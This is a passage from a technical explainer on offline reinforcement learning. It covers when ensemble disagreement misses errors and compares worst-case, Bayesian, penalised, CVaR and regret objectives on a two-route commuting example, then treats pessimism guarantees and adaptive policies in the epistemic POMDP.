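A wrong scale is less serious than a wrong ranking, where disagreement is low but the error is large. This can happen when all the members share a wrong assumption. Suppose a robot arm's log contains only forces between 0 and 1, where the arm's speed equals the force. Above a force of 2, the motor reaches its limit and the speed stays at 2. Each member is a straight line fitted to a resample of 1,000 records with measurement noise of 0.1. At a force of 5, the members predict a speed of about 5 and disagree by only about 0.05. Their error is about 3, or 60 times the disagreement.

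Disagreement can also fall during a rollout even as the predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. They trained models on four simulated tasks and compared 50-step rollouts with the simulator's response to the same actions. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

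Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts drifting towards situations common in the training data. Once a rollout has wrongly moved into a familiar situation, the ensemble members agree about what happens next, although the real robot is in a different state. Recording the highest disagreement so far would flag rollouts that start in unfamiliar states. It would not help with rollouts from familiar states, where errors also grew while disagreement stayed low throughout. Data collection continued while these models were trained, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens with a fixed log. By contrast, when an ensemble in the same paper predicted physical states directly, its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable.

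### Withholding part of the log

An analyst can look for this failure before deployment by creating an artificial gap in the log:

1. Choose an action or region that has plenty of records and resembles the real gaps. For the robot arm, this might be the largest forces in the log.
2. Remove all of its records and train a new ensemble from scratch with the same settings. The removed records must not influence any choice, including when to stop training.
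3. Calculate the disagreement and the prediction error on the removed records, and compare them with the figures for a random held-out sample of the remaining records.
4. Repeat the test for several other regions.

If both error and disagreement rise in the gap, the ensemble has detected the gap. If error rises but disagreement doesn't, the members agree on wrong predictions. If neither rises, the networks have generalised correctly to the gap, and the test provides little evidence about whether disagreement would reveal a mistake. In the two-route example, an ensemble whose members all start at 0.5 would fail this test on withheld main-road trips, because its members would all predict 0.5, while the recorded rate is 0.6.

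A random held-out sample alone is not enough to check the learned models, because it comes from the same state-action pairs as the training data. Xiong and colleagues track the likelihood their models assign to held-out records, which is a sensible check of accuracy where the log has data. Singh withheld whole episodes, but they all showed the same gait on flat ground.

Ni, Derman and colleagues give a small example of the more demanding test, using a slot machine with two arms. Their reward models disagreed about ten times as much on the arm missing from the log as on the other. This is encouraging, but two arms leave few ways to generalise wrongly, so the result may not carry over to a robot with many joints.

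Passing the test is weaker evidence when the real gap lies further from the data. If the analyst withholds the robot arm's data for forces between 0.8 and 1, the straight-line models agree and correctly predict the arm's response, because the arm still behaves linearly there. The same models are badly wrong at a force of 5. Including some models that allow for a speed limit would make the ensemble disagree at that force, but the analyst would have to know that motors have such limits.

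## Decide how the policy should treat the remaining uncertainty

A posterior or an ensemble gives each policy a range of possible returns. For example, the expected number of on-time arrivals from always taking the side street could be anywhere from 0 to 20. To train a policy, the analyst needs a rule that turns each range into one score, and two rules can favour different policies even with the same log and prior.

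Decision theorists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg (1961) described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people are ambiguity-averse and would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, since it would have to be below one half when they bet on red and above one half when they bet on black. The main road is like the first urn, and the side street is like the second.

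### Five objectives

The worst-case objective scores a policy by its lowest return in the consistent set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{C}} J_M(\pi).$$

This is the strongest form of ambiguity aversion, and it needs no prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms under which a person judges each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the same idea to a finite log, replacing $\mathcal{C}$ with the set of all candidate models that fit the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one.

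The Bayesian objective averages over the posterior:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Maximizing expected return averaged over the posterior on environments is ambiguity-neutral. For a static policy, a route with a known on-time rate of 0.5 gets the same score as a route whose on-time rate has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Ghosh and colleagues argue for this objective, as do Ni, Derman and colleagues.

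A third approach keeps one learned model, or an ensemble, and lowers the reward where the uncertainty $U(s,a)$ is high:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Ni, Derman and colleagues relate this penalty to a softened worst case. Imagine an adversary who chooses the distribution of the next state but pays $\alpha$ times the KL divergence for moving away from the estimated one. The value the agent can count on is then

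$$-\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V(s')/\alpha}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{Var}[V(s')].$$

Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The exact formula gives 4.95 for $\alpha = 10$, 4.57 for $\alpha = 1$ and 4.07 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The result moves from the average towards the worst case as $\alpha$ falls and constrains the adversary less. The variance here includes ordinary randomness in outcomes, whereas ensemble disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The penalty that practitioners use therefore resembles this formula but does not follow from it.

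The fourth approach looks at the lower end of the posterior. An analyst can score a policy by the $\alpha$-quantile of $J_M(\pi)$, the value that the return falls below with probability $\alpha$. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over that lower end:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \,\big|\, J_M(\pi) \le q_\alpha(\pi)\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the quantile. The quantile ignores how bad the cases below it are, and CVaR does not. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the Bayesian objective, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case the posterior allows. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) apply CVaR to the return itself, which makes the agent averse to luck as well as to ambiguity.

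Minimax regret, which Savage (1951) proposed, compares a policy with the best one for each MDP:

$$\min_\pi \max_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_M(\pi') - J_M(\pi)\Big].$$

Minimax regret also needs no prior, but it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. An agent that stays on the main road has large regret if the side street is always clear.

### The two routes under each objective

The table gives each rule's score for always taking a given route, in on-time arrivals out of 20. The worst-case and regret rules use exactly 0.6 as the main road's on-time rate, and the other rules use the posterior $\text{Beta}(61,41)$. The last column replaces the side street's uniform prior with the more optimistic $\text{Beta}(3,1)$.

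| Rule | Main road | Side street, uniform prior | Side street, $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior average | 12.0 | 10 | 15 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | 11.0 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 per cent quantile | 10.7 | 2 | 9.3 |
| 10 per cent CVaR | 10.2 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 12 | 12 |

With the uniform prior, every rule favours the main road, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the rules. With $\text{Beta}(3,1)$, the average favours the side street by 3 arrivals and the penalised reward favours it very slightly, while the other rules still favour the main road.

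The rules can also disagree if the log is different. If only 40 of the 100 logged trips had been on time, the main road's expected total would be 8.0. An agent that maximises the average would then choose the side street, with its expected total of 10, while a worst-case agent would still choose the main road, because the side street's worst-case total is 0. The averaging agent switches to the side street once the log has 49 or fewer on-time trips, but the worst-case agent stays on the main road as long as that road has any success at all. With 5 on-time trips in 100, the worst-case agent would still take the main road every day because the side street might be even worse, and it would arrive on time about once in 20 trips.

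Under some rules, mixing the two routes does better than always taking one. If the agent takes the side street with probability $q$ on each trip, its regret is $8(1-q)$ when the side street is always clear and $12q$ when it is always blocked. The two are equal at $q = 0.4$, where the largest regret is 4.8, compared with 8 at $q = 0$. Mixing can also improve the CVaR, since the two routes are unlikely to both turn out badly. With the $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ prior, taking the side street on about 15 per cent of trips raises the 10 per cent CVaR from 10.2 to about 10.6. These policies are still static, because $q$ stays the same whatever happens on earlier trips.

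The log does not determine which rule to use. A Bayesian can argue that the analyst should give especially bad outcomes lower rewards and then average, without adding a separate aversion to ambiguity. This argument is good when the prior has some basis, such as reports from other drivers. It is weaker when the action is an untried drug and the prior is a software default, because the average then depends on a number that nobody has reason to believe.

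### Methods that use only logged actions

Many offline algorithms contain no explicit worst case. They estimate $Q$ by a Bellman update, or backup, that considers only next actions found in the log:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s',a').$$

Ni, Derman and colleagues prove that if this update converges, its result is the solution of a worst-case problem. The argument runs as follows, with rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$:

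1. At covered pairs, let every MDP in the set match the frequencies in the log. At uncovered pairs, let every MDP send the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Allow any reward at the uncovered pairs and in the absorbing state.
2. The worst reward is $-r_{\max}$ at every step. The absorbing state's value $x$ therefore satisfies $x = -r_{\max} + \gamma x$, which gives $x = -r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Every uncovered pair has the same value.
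3. No policy can earn less than this in any MDP, so an uncovered action never beats a logged one. The maximum over all actions then equals the maximum over logged actions, which is the update above.

Ignoring unlogged actions amounts to assuming that each one earns the lowest possible reward forever. Ni, Derman and colleagues count several well-known methods, including BCQ and IQL, among those that do this.

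In the four-state example, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, this assumption gives $b$ in state 4 a value of 0. Its value is at least 3.6 in every environment in the consistent set, because the agent can go back to $a$ after one try. Both values lead to the same choice, since always choosing $a$ is worth at least 4. The two approaches also agree whenever every state has a logged action and the analyst knows nothing about the uncovered pairs. In the worst case, an untried action gives the lowest reward and leads to the worst state, which is never better than the best logged action.

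Outside knowledge can change the worst-case choice. Suppose an engineer knows that $b$ in state 4 leads to a state worth 6, while $a$ in state 4 is worth 4. The worst case for $b$ is then $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, which is more than 4, so a worst-case agent should take $b$, but an algorithm restricted to logged actions still won't.

These algorithms can also be too trusting. The set in step 1 treats the logged frequencies as exact, so a pair with one lucky record has no uncertainty at all. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a smoother rule for tasks with $H$ steps, which subtracts

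$$\Gamma(s,a) = \frac{C\,H \log(H|S||A|/\delta)}{\sqrt{\max(n(s,a),\,1)}}$$

from the estimated value, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. A pair with no records gets the same penalty as a pair with one, and the penalty shrinks as records accumulate.

### The guarantee for pessimism

Pessimism can help even when the log covers every action. Suppose the driver's log also has ten other routes, each with a single trip and a true on-time rate of 0.3. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of those trips was on time. An agent that compares raw averages would then choose a route whose only trip was on time over the main road, which has an average of 60 per cent, and would arrive on time 6 fewer times in every 20 trips, on average. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average prevents this, because the main road scores $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ and a one-trip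 route scores at most 0. Posterior averaging with a uniform prior does not prevent it, because one success in one trip gives a mean of 0.67, but a prior that gives most back routes a low on-time rate would.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. The agent's choice depends on the same random errors as its estimates, so it tends to choose actions whose errors are favourable. Their algorithm works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. At each step it estimates the backup from the log, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, limits the result to the possible range of returns, and picks the action with the highest value. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair and step, the shortfall from the optimal policy satisfies

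$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions the optimal policy visits, so gaps elsewhere in the log do not affect the bound. In the four-state example, if always choosing $a$ is optimal, the bound depends on the thousands of records of $a$ and not on how little the log contains about $b$.

Uehara and Sun prove a similar guarantee with a short argument that works for any MDP. Let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the lowest return of policy $\pi$ among the models that fit the log, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $\hat V$.

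1. If the true MDP is among those models, no policy's true return is below its lowest return, so $J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi)$.
2. By the choice of $\hat\pi$, $\hat V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi)$ for every other policy $\pi$.
3. Together these give $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)$.

The right-hand side measures only how far the worst case underestimates the return of $\pi$. If the log covers $\pi$ well, all the models that fit the log give $\pi$ nearly the same return, so the difference is small. The learned policy then does nearly as well as $\pi$, however much the models differ on the rest of the environment, and the agent doesn't need to find out which model is true.

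For a finite class of models $\mathcal{M}$, Uehara and Sun prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for all policies $\pi$ at once, including adaptive ones. Here $n$ is the number of records, $C_\pi$ is a concentrability coefficient for $\pi$, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With both constants set to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, 1,000 models, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 3.1 out of a possible 10 when $C_\pi = 1$. For a policy with $C_\pi = 250$, like the one that spends 30 per cent of its time on $b$ in state 1, it is about 50, which rules out nothing.

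### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee compares the pessimistic agent only with policies the log covers. When the side street's true rate is 0.9, the agent stays on the main road and gets 12 arrivals, although the side street would have given it 18. The guarantee still holds, because $\hat V$ for the side street is 0 and the bound therefore allows a shortfall of up to 18.

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as optimal, and they prove a matching lower bound for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The lower bound divides an algorithm's shortfall by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, so it forgives large losses when the log covers the optimal policy badly. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show how much depends on this yardstick. They studied slot machines with at least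 one record per arm and rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ in the log. A negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, zero is neutral, and a positive $\alpha$ is optimistic. Over a wide range of $\alpha$ on both sides of zero, the largest possible regret is the same up to a logarithmic factor. Judged by the plain worst case over environments, pessimism has no advantage.

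Which rule does better depends on the log. Pessimism does well when the log has many records of at least one good arm. Optimism does well when the log has many records of all the bad arms and few of the good ones, because the agent can then rule out the bad arms. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 arms. They also argue that logs that favour pessimism are more common. If 5 of 10 arms, chosen at random, have plenty of records, their regret bound is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. Real logs are not random in this way, but when an experienced decision-maker produced the log, it is usually even more likely to have many records of a good arm, since experts tend to repeat actions that work.

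Results on simulated robots fit this account. Ni, Derman and colleagues report that Zhai and colleagues (2024) turned the penalty in MOPO, an early penalised method, into a bonus. The change worked well on a log of a running robot taking random actions, but worse on other tasks. In Ni, Derman and colleagues' own 2026 tests on 33 datasets, an unpenalised Bayesian method roughly matched the leading conservative methods overall and did best on low-quality logs. That method's policy also adapts after deployment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

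Ni, Derman and colleagues also give a theorem meant to show that the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy by a provable margin, which is a difference between two coverage coefficients. But in the two-armed example behind the proof, the worst-case policy never pulls the uncertain arm. Its coefficient is therefore zero under their definition and the margin is negative, so the theorem does not establish an advantage there. No theorem could show that one objective is better in every MDP, because a policy that always takes the main road does better if the side street's rate is 0.3 and worse if it is 0.9.

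#### Choosing the penalty

With the $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ prior, the penalised agent takes the side street if $\lambda$ is below about 1.05 and the main road if it is above. If the ensemble's disagreement is ten times too small, the switch happens at about 10.5. The log has no side-street outcomes to tune $\lambda$ on, so the analyst must choose $\lambda$ by judgement or try several values in the true environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. In the slot-machine example of Ni, Derman and colleagues, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the logged arm however good the other one is.

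The penalties derived from theory are safe but often very large. With $C = 1$, ten steps, four states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the count-based formula gives a state-action pair with one record a penalty of about 74, although the return cannot exceed 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action $a$ in state 1 has 3,988 records, and its penalty is still 1.2, which is more than any single reward.

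Penalties can also add up to more than the uncertainty in the total return over a long task. Suppose a policy visits 100 different state-action pairs, and the estimated reward at each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total error has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, but subtracting one standard deviation at each pair removes 10. Subtracting 10 is appropriate only if the errors share a cause that pushes them all in the same direction. A quantile or CVaR of the whole return accounts for how the errors are correlated, provided the posterior represents those correlations correctly.

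The guarantees also depend on assumptions that learned models may not meet. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires the penalty to exceed the error everywhere, but the errors in Singh's robot tests were mostly larger than the ensemble's disagreement. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues say in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (2022) that reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Uehara and Sun's method avoids uncertainty estimates for individual state-action pairs, but it requires the true MDP to be among the candidate models and searches for the worst model for every policy. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues class the method as computationally intractable in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (2022).

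A popular shortcut is to penalise the policy for differing from the behaviour policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that this biases the result even with infinite data. Suppose a huge log shows on-time rates of 0.6 for the main road and 0.9 for the side street, and the driver took the main road 90 per cent of the time. Maximising the reward minus 0.5 times the KL divergence from the driver's policy gives

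$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_\beta(a)\, e^{r(a)/0.5},$$

which takes the side street on only 17 per cent of trips. The agent knows which route is better and still mostly takes the other one. A penalty based on uncertainty would have vanished with that much data.

### When the true MDP does not matter

Minimax regret measures how much harm not knowing which MDP is true can do. If some policy's largest regret over the consistent set is small, that policy is nearly optimal whichever MDP is true. If the main road is on time 95 per cent of the time, always taking it loses at most 1 on-time arrival in 20 trips, whatever the side street's rate, compared with at most 8 in 20 when the main road's rate is 60 per cent.

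Control theory has a striking example in which a completely reliable policy exists although the system remains unknown. van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, consider systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and an input. The goal is to stabilise the system, which means choosing inputs that bring the state back to zero from any starting point. One of their examples has a state with two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an input $u$. Without control, $x_1$ grows by half at every step. The log has only two transitions:

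| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0)$ | $-1$ | $(0.5,\ 1)$ |
| $(0.5,\ 1)$ | $-1$ | $(-0.25,\ 1)$ |

The systems that fit this log are

$$x_1' = 1.5x_1 + u + a_1\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + u),$$
$$x_2' = x_1 + 0.5x_2 + a_2\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + u),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be any numbers. The true system has $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, but the log cannot show this, because the expression in brackets is zero in both records.

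A controller can keep it at zero by always choosing $u = -x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The unknown numbers then have no effect, and every system in the set behaves in the same way:

$$x_1' = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The state shrinks by about 13 per cent per step in the long run, so the controller stabilises all the systems at once. Van Waarde and colleagues show that no other controller of this linear form does. The formula reproduces both logged inputs, so the controller stays within the behaviour recorded in the log. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), a later review, notes that this kind of design is naturally a problem of robust control, the branch of control theory that seeks one controller for a whole set of possible systems.

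Even if every possible system has a good controller, no single controller may work for all of them. In another example from van Waarde and colleagues, the system is $x' = ax + u$, and the single record starts at $x = 0$, so it contains no information about $a$. A controller $u = Kx$ stabilises the system if $a + K$ lies between −1 and 1. For $a = 1$, $K$ must be between −2 and 0, and for $a = -1$ it must be between 0 and 2, so no $K$ works for both.

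How much information the log must contain also depends on the goal. van Waarde and colleagues prove that if the controller must minimise a quadratic cost, which adds up squared deviations of the state and squared inputs over time, the log must contain enough information to identify the system completely. The only exception is a special case in which the best input is always zero. Their results assume linear systems and noise-free measurements. The theorem about quadratic cost covers only exactly optimal controllers, so it does not establish how much data a nearly optimal one would need.

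## Let the policy react to what it sees after deployment

The policies compared so far were static, so they would ignore even a long run of late arrivals. An adaptive policy can respond to what it observes after deployment, and an agent can plan in advance how to use those observations.

### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues turn the uncertainty that a log leaves into a problem of this kind, the epistemic POMDP:

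1. The full state is a pair $(s, M)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $M$ is the MDP the agent is in.
2. At the start of an episode, chance draws $M$ from the posterior $P(M \mid D)$ and then draws the first state from $\rho_M$.
3. When the agent takes action $a$, the next state follows $T_M(s' \mid s, a)$ and the reward follows $M$ too. $M$ itself stays the same for the whole episode.
4. The agent observes the states and rewards but never $M$.

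Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes deployment as dropping the agent into one of the environments that fit its training data without telling it which one. The deployed agent acts in a single ordinary MDP. Treating that MDP as a random draw is only a way to include uncertainty about which MDP it is in the calculation.

The return in this POMDP equals the Bayesian objective. With probability $P(M \mid D)$ the episode takes place in $M$, where the policy's expected return is $J_M(\pi)$. Averaging over the draw gives

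$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

This holds for both static and adaptive policies, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is also the best under the Bayesian objective.

In a known MDP, some static policy is always optimal, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. In the epistemic POMDP, the agent's current observation does not include $M$, but earlier rewards and transitions carry information about it, so the optimal policy generally depends on the history.

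If the environment $M$ were redrawn at random at every step, an agent could learn nothing lasting about it. Ni, Derman and colleagues therefore keep the same model for a whole rollout when they train a policy.

### Updating the belief

A policy that depends on the whole history would be unwieldy, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that it needs only two things, the current state and a belief about $M$. They write the belief relative to the posterior from the log:

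$$b(h)(M) = \frac{P(M \mid h, D)}{P(M \mid D)}.$$

It starts at 1 for every MDP. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the new belief is

$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\; p_M(r, s' \mid s, a),$$

rescaled so that its average over the posterior is 1. This is Bayes' rule again, with a record from deployment in place of one from the log. The agent's own action probabilities cancel out, because it chooses actions from what it has observed. It therefore avoids the problem of a logger who acted on information that nobody recorded.

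With a uniform prior on the side street's on-time rate $p$, the belief after one on-time arrival there is $b(p) = 2p$. A rate of 0.9 has 1.8 times its original weight, a rate of 0.1 has 0.2 times, and the expected rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If that first trip is late instead, the belief is $b(p) = 2(1-p)$ and the expected rate falls to 1/3. Main-road trips don't change the belief about the side street.

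Adding the belief to the state, following Bellman's idea, gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP that Duff brought into reinforcement learning. Its optimal value function satisfies

$$V(s, b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s', b')\big],$$

where the expectation covers $M$ under the current belief, along with the reward and the next state. Because $b'$ appears on the right, an action can be worth taking for what it teaches the agent, even if its immediate reward is poor.

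With an ensemble, the belief is a list of weights, one per member. Members that predict rewards and next states can supply the probabilities for the update directly. The method of Ghosh and colleagues uses an ensemble of $Q$ functions, which make no such predictions, so it replaces the log-probability with minus the squared error in the Bellman equation:

$$\log \hat p_k = -\Big(Q_k(s,b,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_k(s',b,a')\Big)^2.$$

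Suppose two members have errors of 0.5 and 2 on one transition. The first member's weight then grows relative to the second's by a factor of $e^{4 - 0.25}$, or about 43. If the analyst records the same rewards in units half as large, both errors double and the factor becomes about 3.3 million. A true likelihood ratio would not depend on the units, so these weights are better understood as a rough guide to which value functions fit the episode.

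Updating cannot restore a possibility that the ensemble leaves out. If the ensemble's only candidate rates for the side street are 0.2 and 0.5, the agent will never choose that street over a main road with a rate of 0.6.

### Twenty trips with a trial

An agent that always takes the main road expects $20 \times 0.598 = 11.96$ on-time arrivals. Consider a simple adaptive policy that takes the side street on the first trip and keeps it for the other 19 only if that trip was on time. With a uniform prior:

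- The first trip adds 0.5 on average.
- With probability 1/2 the agent is on time. The expected rate is then 2/3, and the remaining trips add $19 \times 2/3 = 12.67$.
- With probability 1/2 it is late, and 19 trips by the main road add 11.36.

The total is $0.5 + 6.33 + 5.68 = 12.51$. If the side street never works, the agent wastes one trip and gets 11.36.

This policy does worse when the side street works 30 per cent of the time than when it never works. The agent then has a 30 per cent chance of a successful first trip, which commits it to a bad route for the other 19. Overall it averages 9.96, two fewer than on the main road.

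A better policy keeps checking. Suppose $n$ trips remain and the agent has made $u$ on-time and $l$ late trips by the side street. Its expected rate there is $q = (u+1)/(u+l+2)$, and the best it can expect from the remaining trips is

$$V_n(u,l) = \max\Big\{0.598\,n,\;\; q\big[1 + V_{n-1}(u+1,l)\big] + (1-q)\,V_{n-1}(u,l+1)\Big\}.$$

The first option is to take the main road on every trip. The agent has no reason to start on the main road and try the side street later, since it would learn nothing about the side street in the meantime and would have fewer trips left on which to use what it eventually learns. The formula uses a fixed rate for the main road, because 20 more trips would barely change an estimate based on 100.

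Working backwards from $V_0 = 0$ gives $V_{20}(0,0) = 12.97$. The resulting policy leaves the side street if the first trip is late. Otherwise it stays as long as enough trips there have been on time, for example at least 1 of the first 2, 6 of the first 10, and 12 of the first 19. The required share rises because fewer trips remain that could benefit from better information.

| Side street's true rate | Always main road | One trial, then commit | Best adaptive policy |
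|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Average over the uniform prior | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 |

An agent that knew the side street's rate before the first trip would average $20 \times (1 + 0.598^2)/2 = 13.58$. Full knowledge therefore adds 1.62 arrivals, and the best adaptive policy gains 1.01 of them. The agent should be willing to give up as much as the remaining 0.61 arrivals to get the rate from a local driver first. Asking would be pointless in any single known MDP. Ghosh notes more generally that acting well under this kind of uncertainty may require actions taken to gather information.

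The Bayesian objective does not always favour a trial. If the side street has a $\text{Beta}(1,3)$ prior, with mean 0.25, knowing its true rate from the start would add only 0.13 expected arrivals over 20 trips. A single trial loses 0.35 expected arrivals, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays on the main road throughout.

### Where static policies get stuck

The static policy loses about one arrival in the two-route example, but it can lose far more in tasks where it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Ghosh describes a game in which an agent guesses an image's label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A static policy that always picks the most likely label will repeat that guess forever if it is wrong.

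Suppose the agent gives four possible labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04. Guessing them from most to least likely takes 1.44 guesses on average. A static policy can avoid getting stuck only by guessing at random, and the best one guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. It needs about 2.99 guesses on average, because it sometimes repeats labels it has already found to be wrong.

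Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap between adaptive and static policies can grow without limit. Their example is a chain of states numbered from $-n$ to $n$. The agent starts at 0, moves one step left or right at a time, and loses 1 point per step, without discounting, until the episode ends. There are two possible MDPs: the episode ends at state $n$ in $M_1$ and at $-n$ in $M_2$. No logged trajectory reached either end, so with equal priors each MDP has a posterior probability of 1/2.

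An adaptive agent can walk right for $n$ steps. If the episode doesn't end there, the agent knows it is in $M_2$, turns round and walks $2n$ steps to the other end. Its return is $-n$ in $M_1$ and $-3n$ in $M_2$, for an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3n) = -2n.$$

A static agent moves right from state $k$ with a fixed probability $p_k$, whether or not it has already been to one of the ends. Let $\tau(n)$ and $\tau(-n)$ be the expected numbers of steps it takes to reach each end. Its average return is $-\tfrac{1}{2}[\tau(n) + \tau(-n)]$, and the proof bounds the sum as follows:

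1. To visit both ends, the agent must go out to one of them and come back through 0. The proof therefore bounds the sum from below by the expected time for such a round trip.
2. Let $\ell_k = p_k/(1-p_k)$ be the odds of moving right. Standard formulas for random walks give the time in each direction as a sum over pairs of states. If a pair contributes a product of odds $x = \ell_j \cdots \ell_k$ in one direction, it contributes $1/x$ in the other. A lean to the right speeds up the walk to the right and slows down the walk back.
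3. Since $x + 1/x$ is at least 2, with equality when the odds are even, no choice of probabilities makes both directions fast. There are roughly $n^2/2$ pairs, so the round trip takes on the order of $n^2$ steps.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that no static policy gets a return above $-n^2/2$. For $n = 10$, that bound is $-50$, while the adaptive policy averages $-20$. The actual gap is much wider. An agent that moves left or right with equal probability takes $3n^2$ steps on average, for a return of about $-300$, and choosing the best probability for each state improves this only to about $-289$. An agent that always moves right gets $-10$ in $M_1$ but never finishes in $M_2$.

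This result depends on whether the policy has memory, not on whether it optimizes for the average or the worst case. A worst-case agent with memory could choose its first direction by coin toss and then search the chain in the same way, and it would average $-20$ in each MDP. Pessimism does badly on the chain only when the policy is static, as it is in most conservative algorithms.

In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues tested agents in a room with four doors, where an image indicated which one was unlocked. A version with a penalty for ensemble disagreement often stopped moving before trying any door. In one case, two value functions disagreed about moving right and moving up, but both gave staying put a middling value, so staying put scored highest after the penalty. The adaptive version often got out even when only one ensemble member had recognised the image correctly.

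### An arm missing from the log

Ni, Derman and colleagues tested adaptation on their two-armed slot machine. The log contains 1,000 pulls, all of arm 0, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. The agents learn from an ensemble of reward models trained on this log and then play episodes of 100 pulls. The test uses five true payout rates for arm 1 (0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.99), with 20 episodes for each.

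The agents are trained with different values of $\lambda$ in a penalty $\lambda U(a)$, which lowers the reward for an uncertain arm. The agent with $\lambda = 0$ maximises the Bayesian objective and learns to try arm 1 at the start of an episode, then settle on the arm that seems better. A heavily penalised agent always pulls arm 0. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the penalised ones when arm 1 was worse, and clearly more when arm 1 was better.

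A trial is worthwhile in this task because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Five trial pulls of an arm that gives a reward 1 per cent of the time lose about 2.5 rewards out of 50, while finding an arm that rewards 99 per cent of the time can gain up to 49. If the arm's rate is 0.55, the agent can gain at most 5 rewards, and 100 pulls are too few to tell the arms apart reliably. Telling 0.55 from 0.5 takes more than 300 pulls, by the same argument that gave a minimum of 81 records for telling 0.45 from 0.55.

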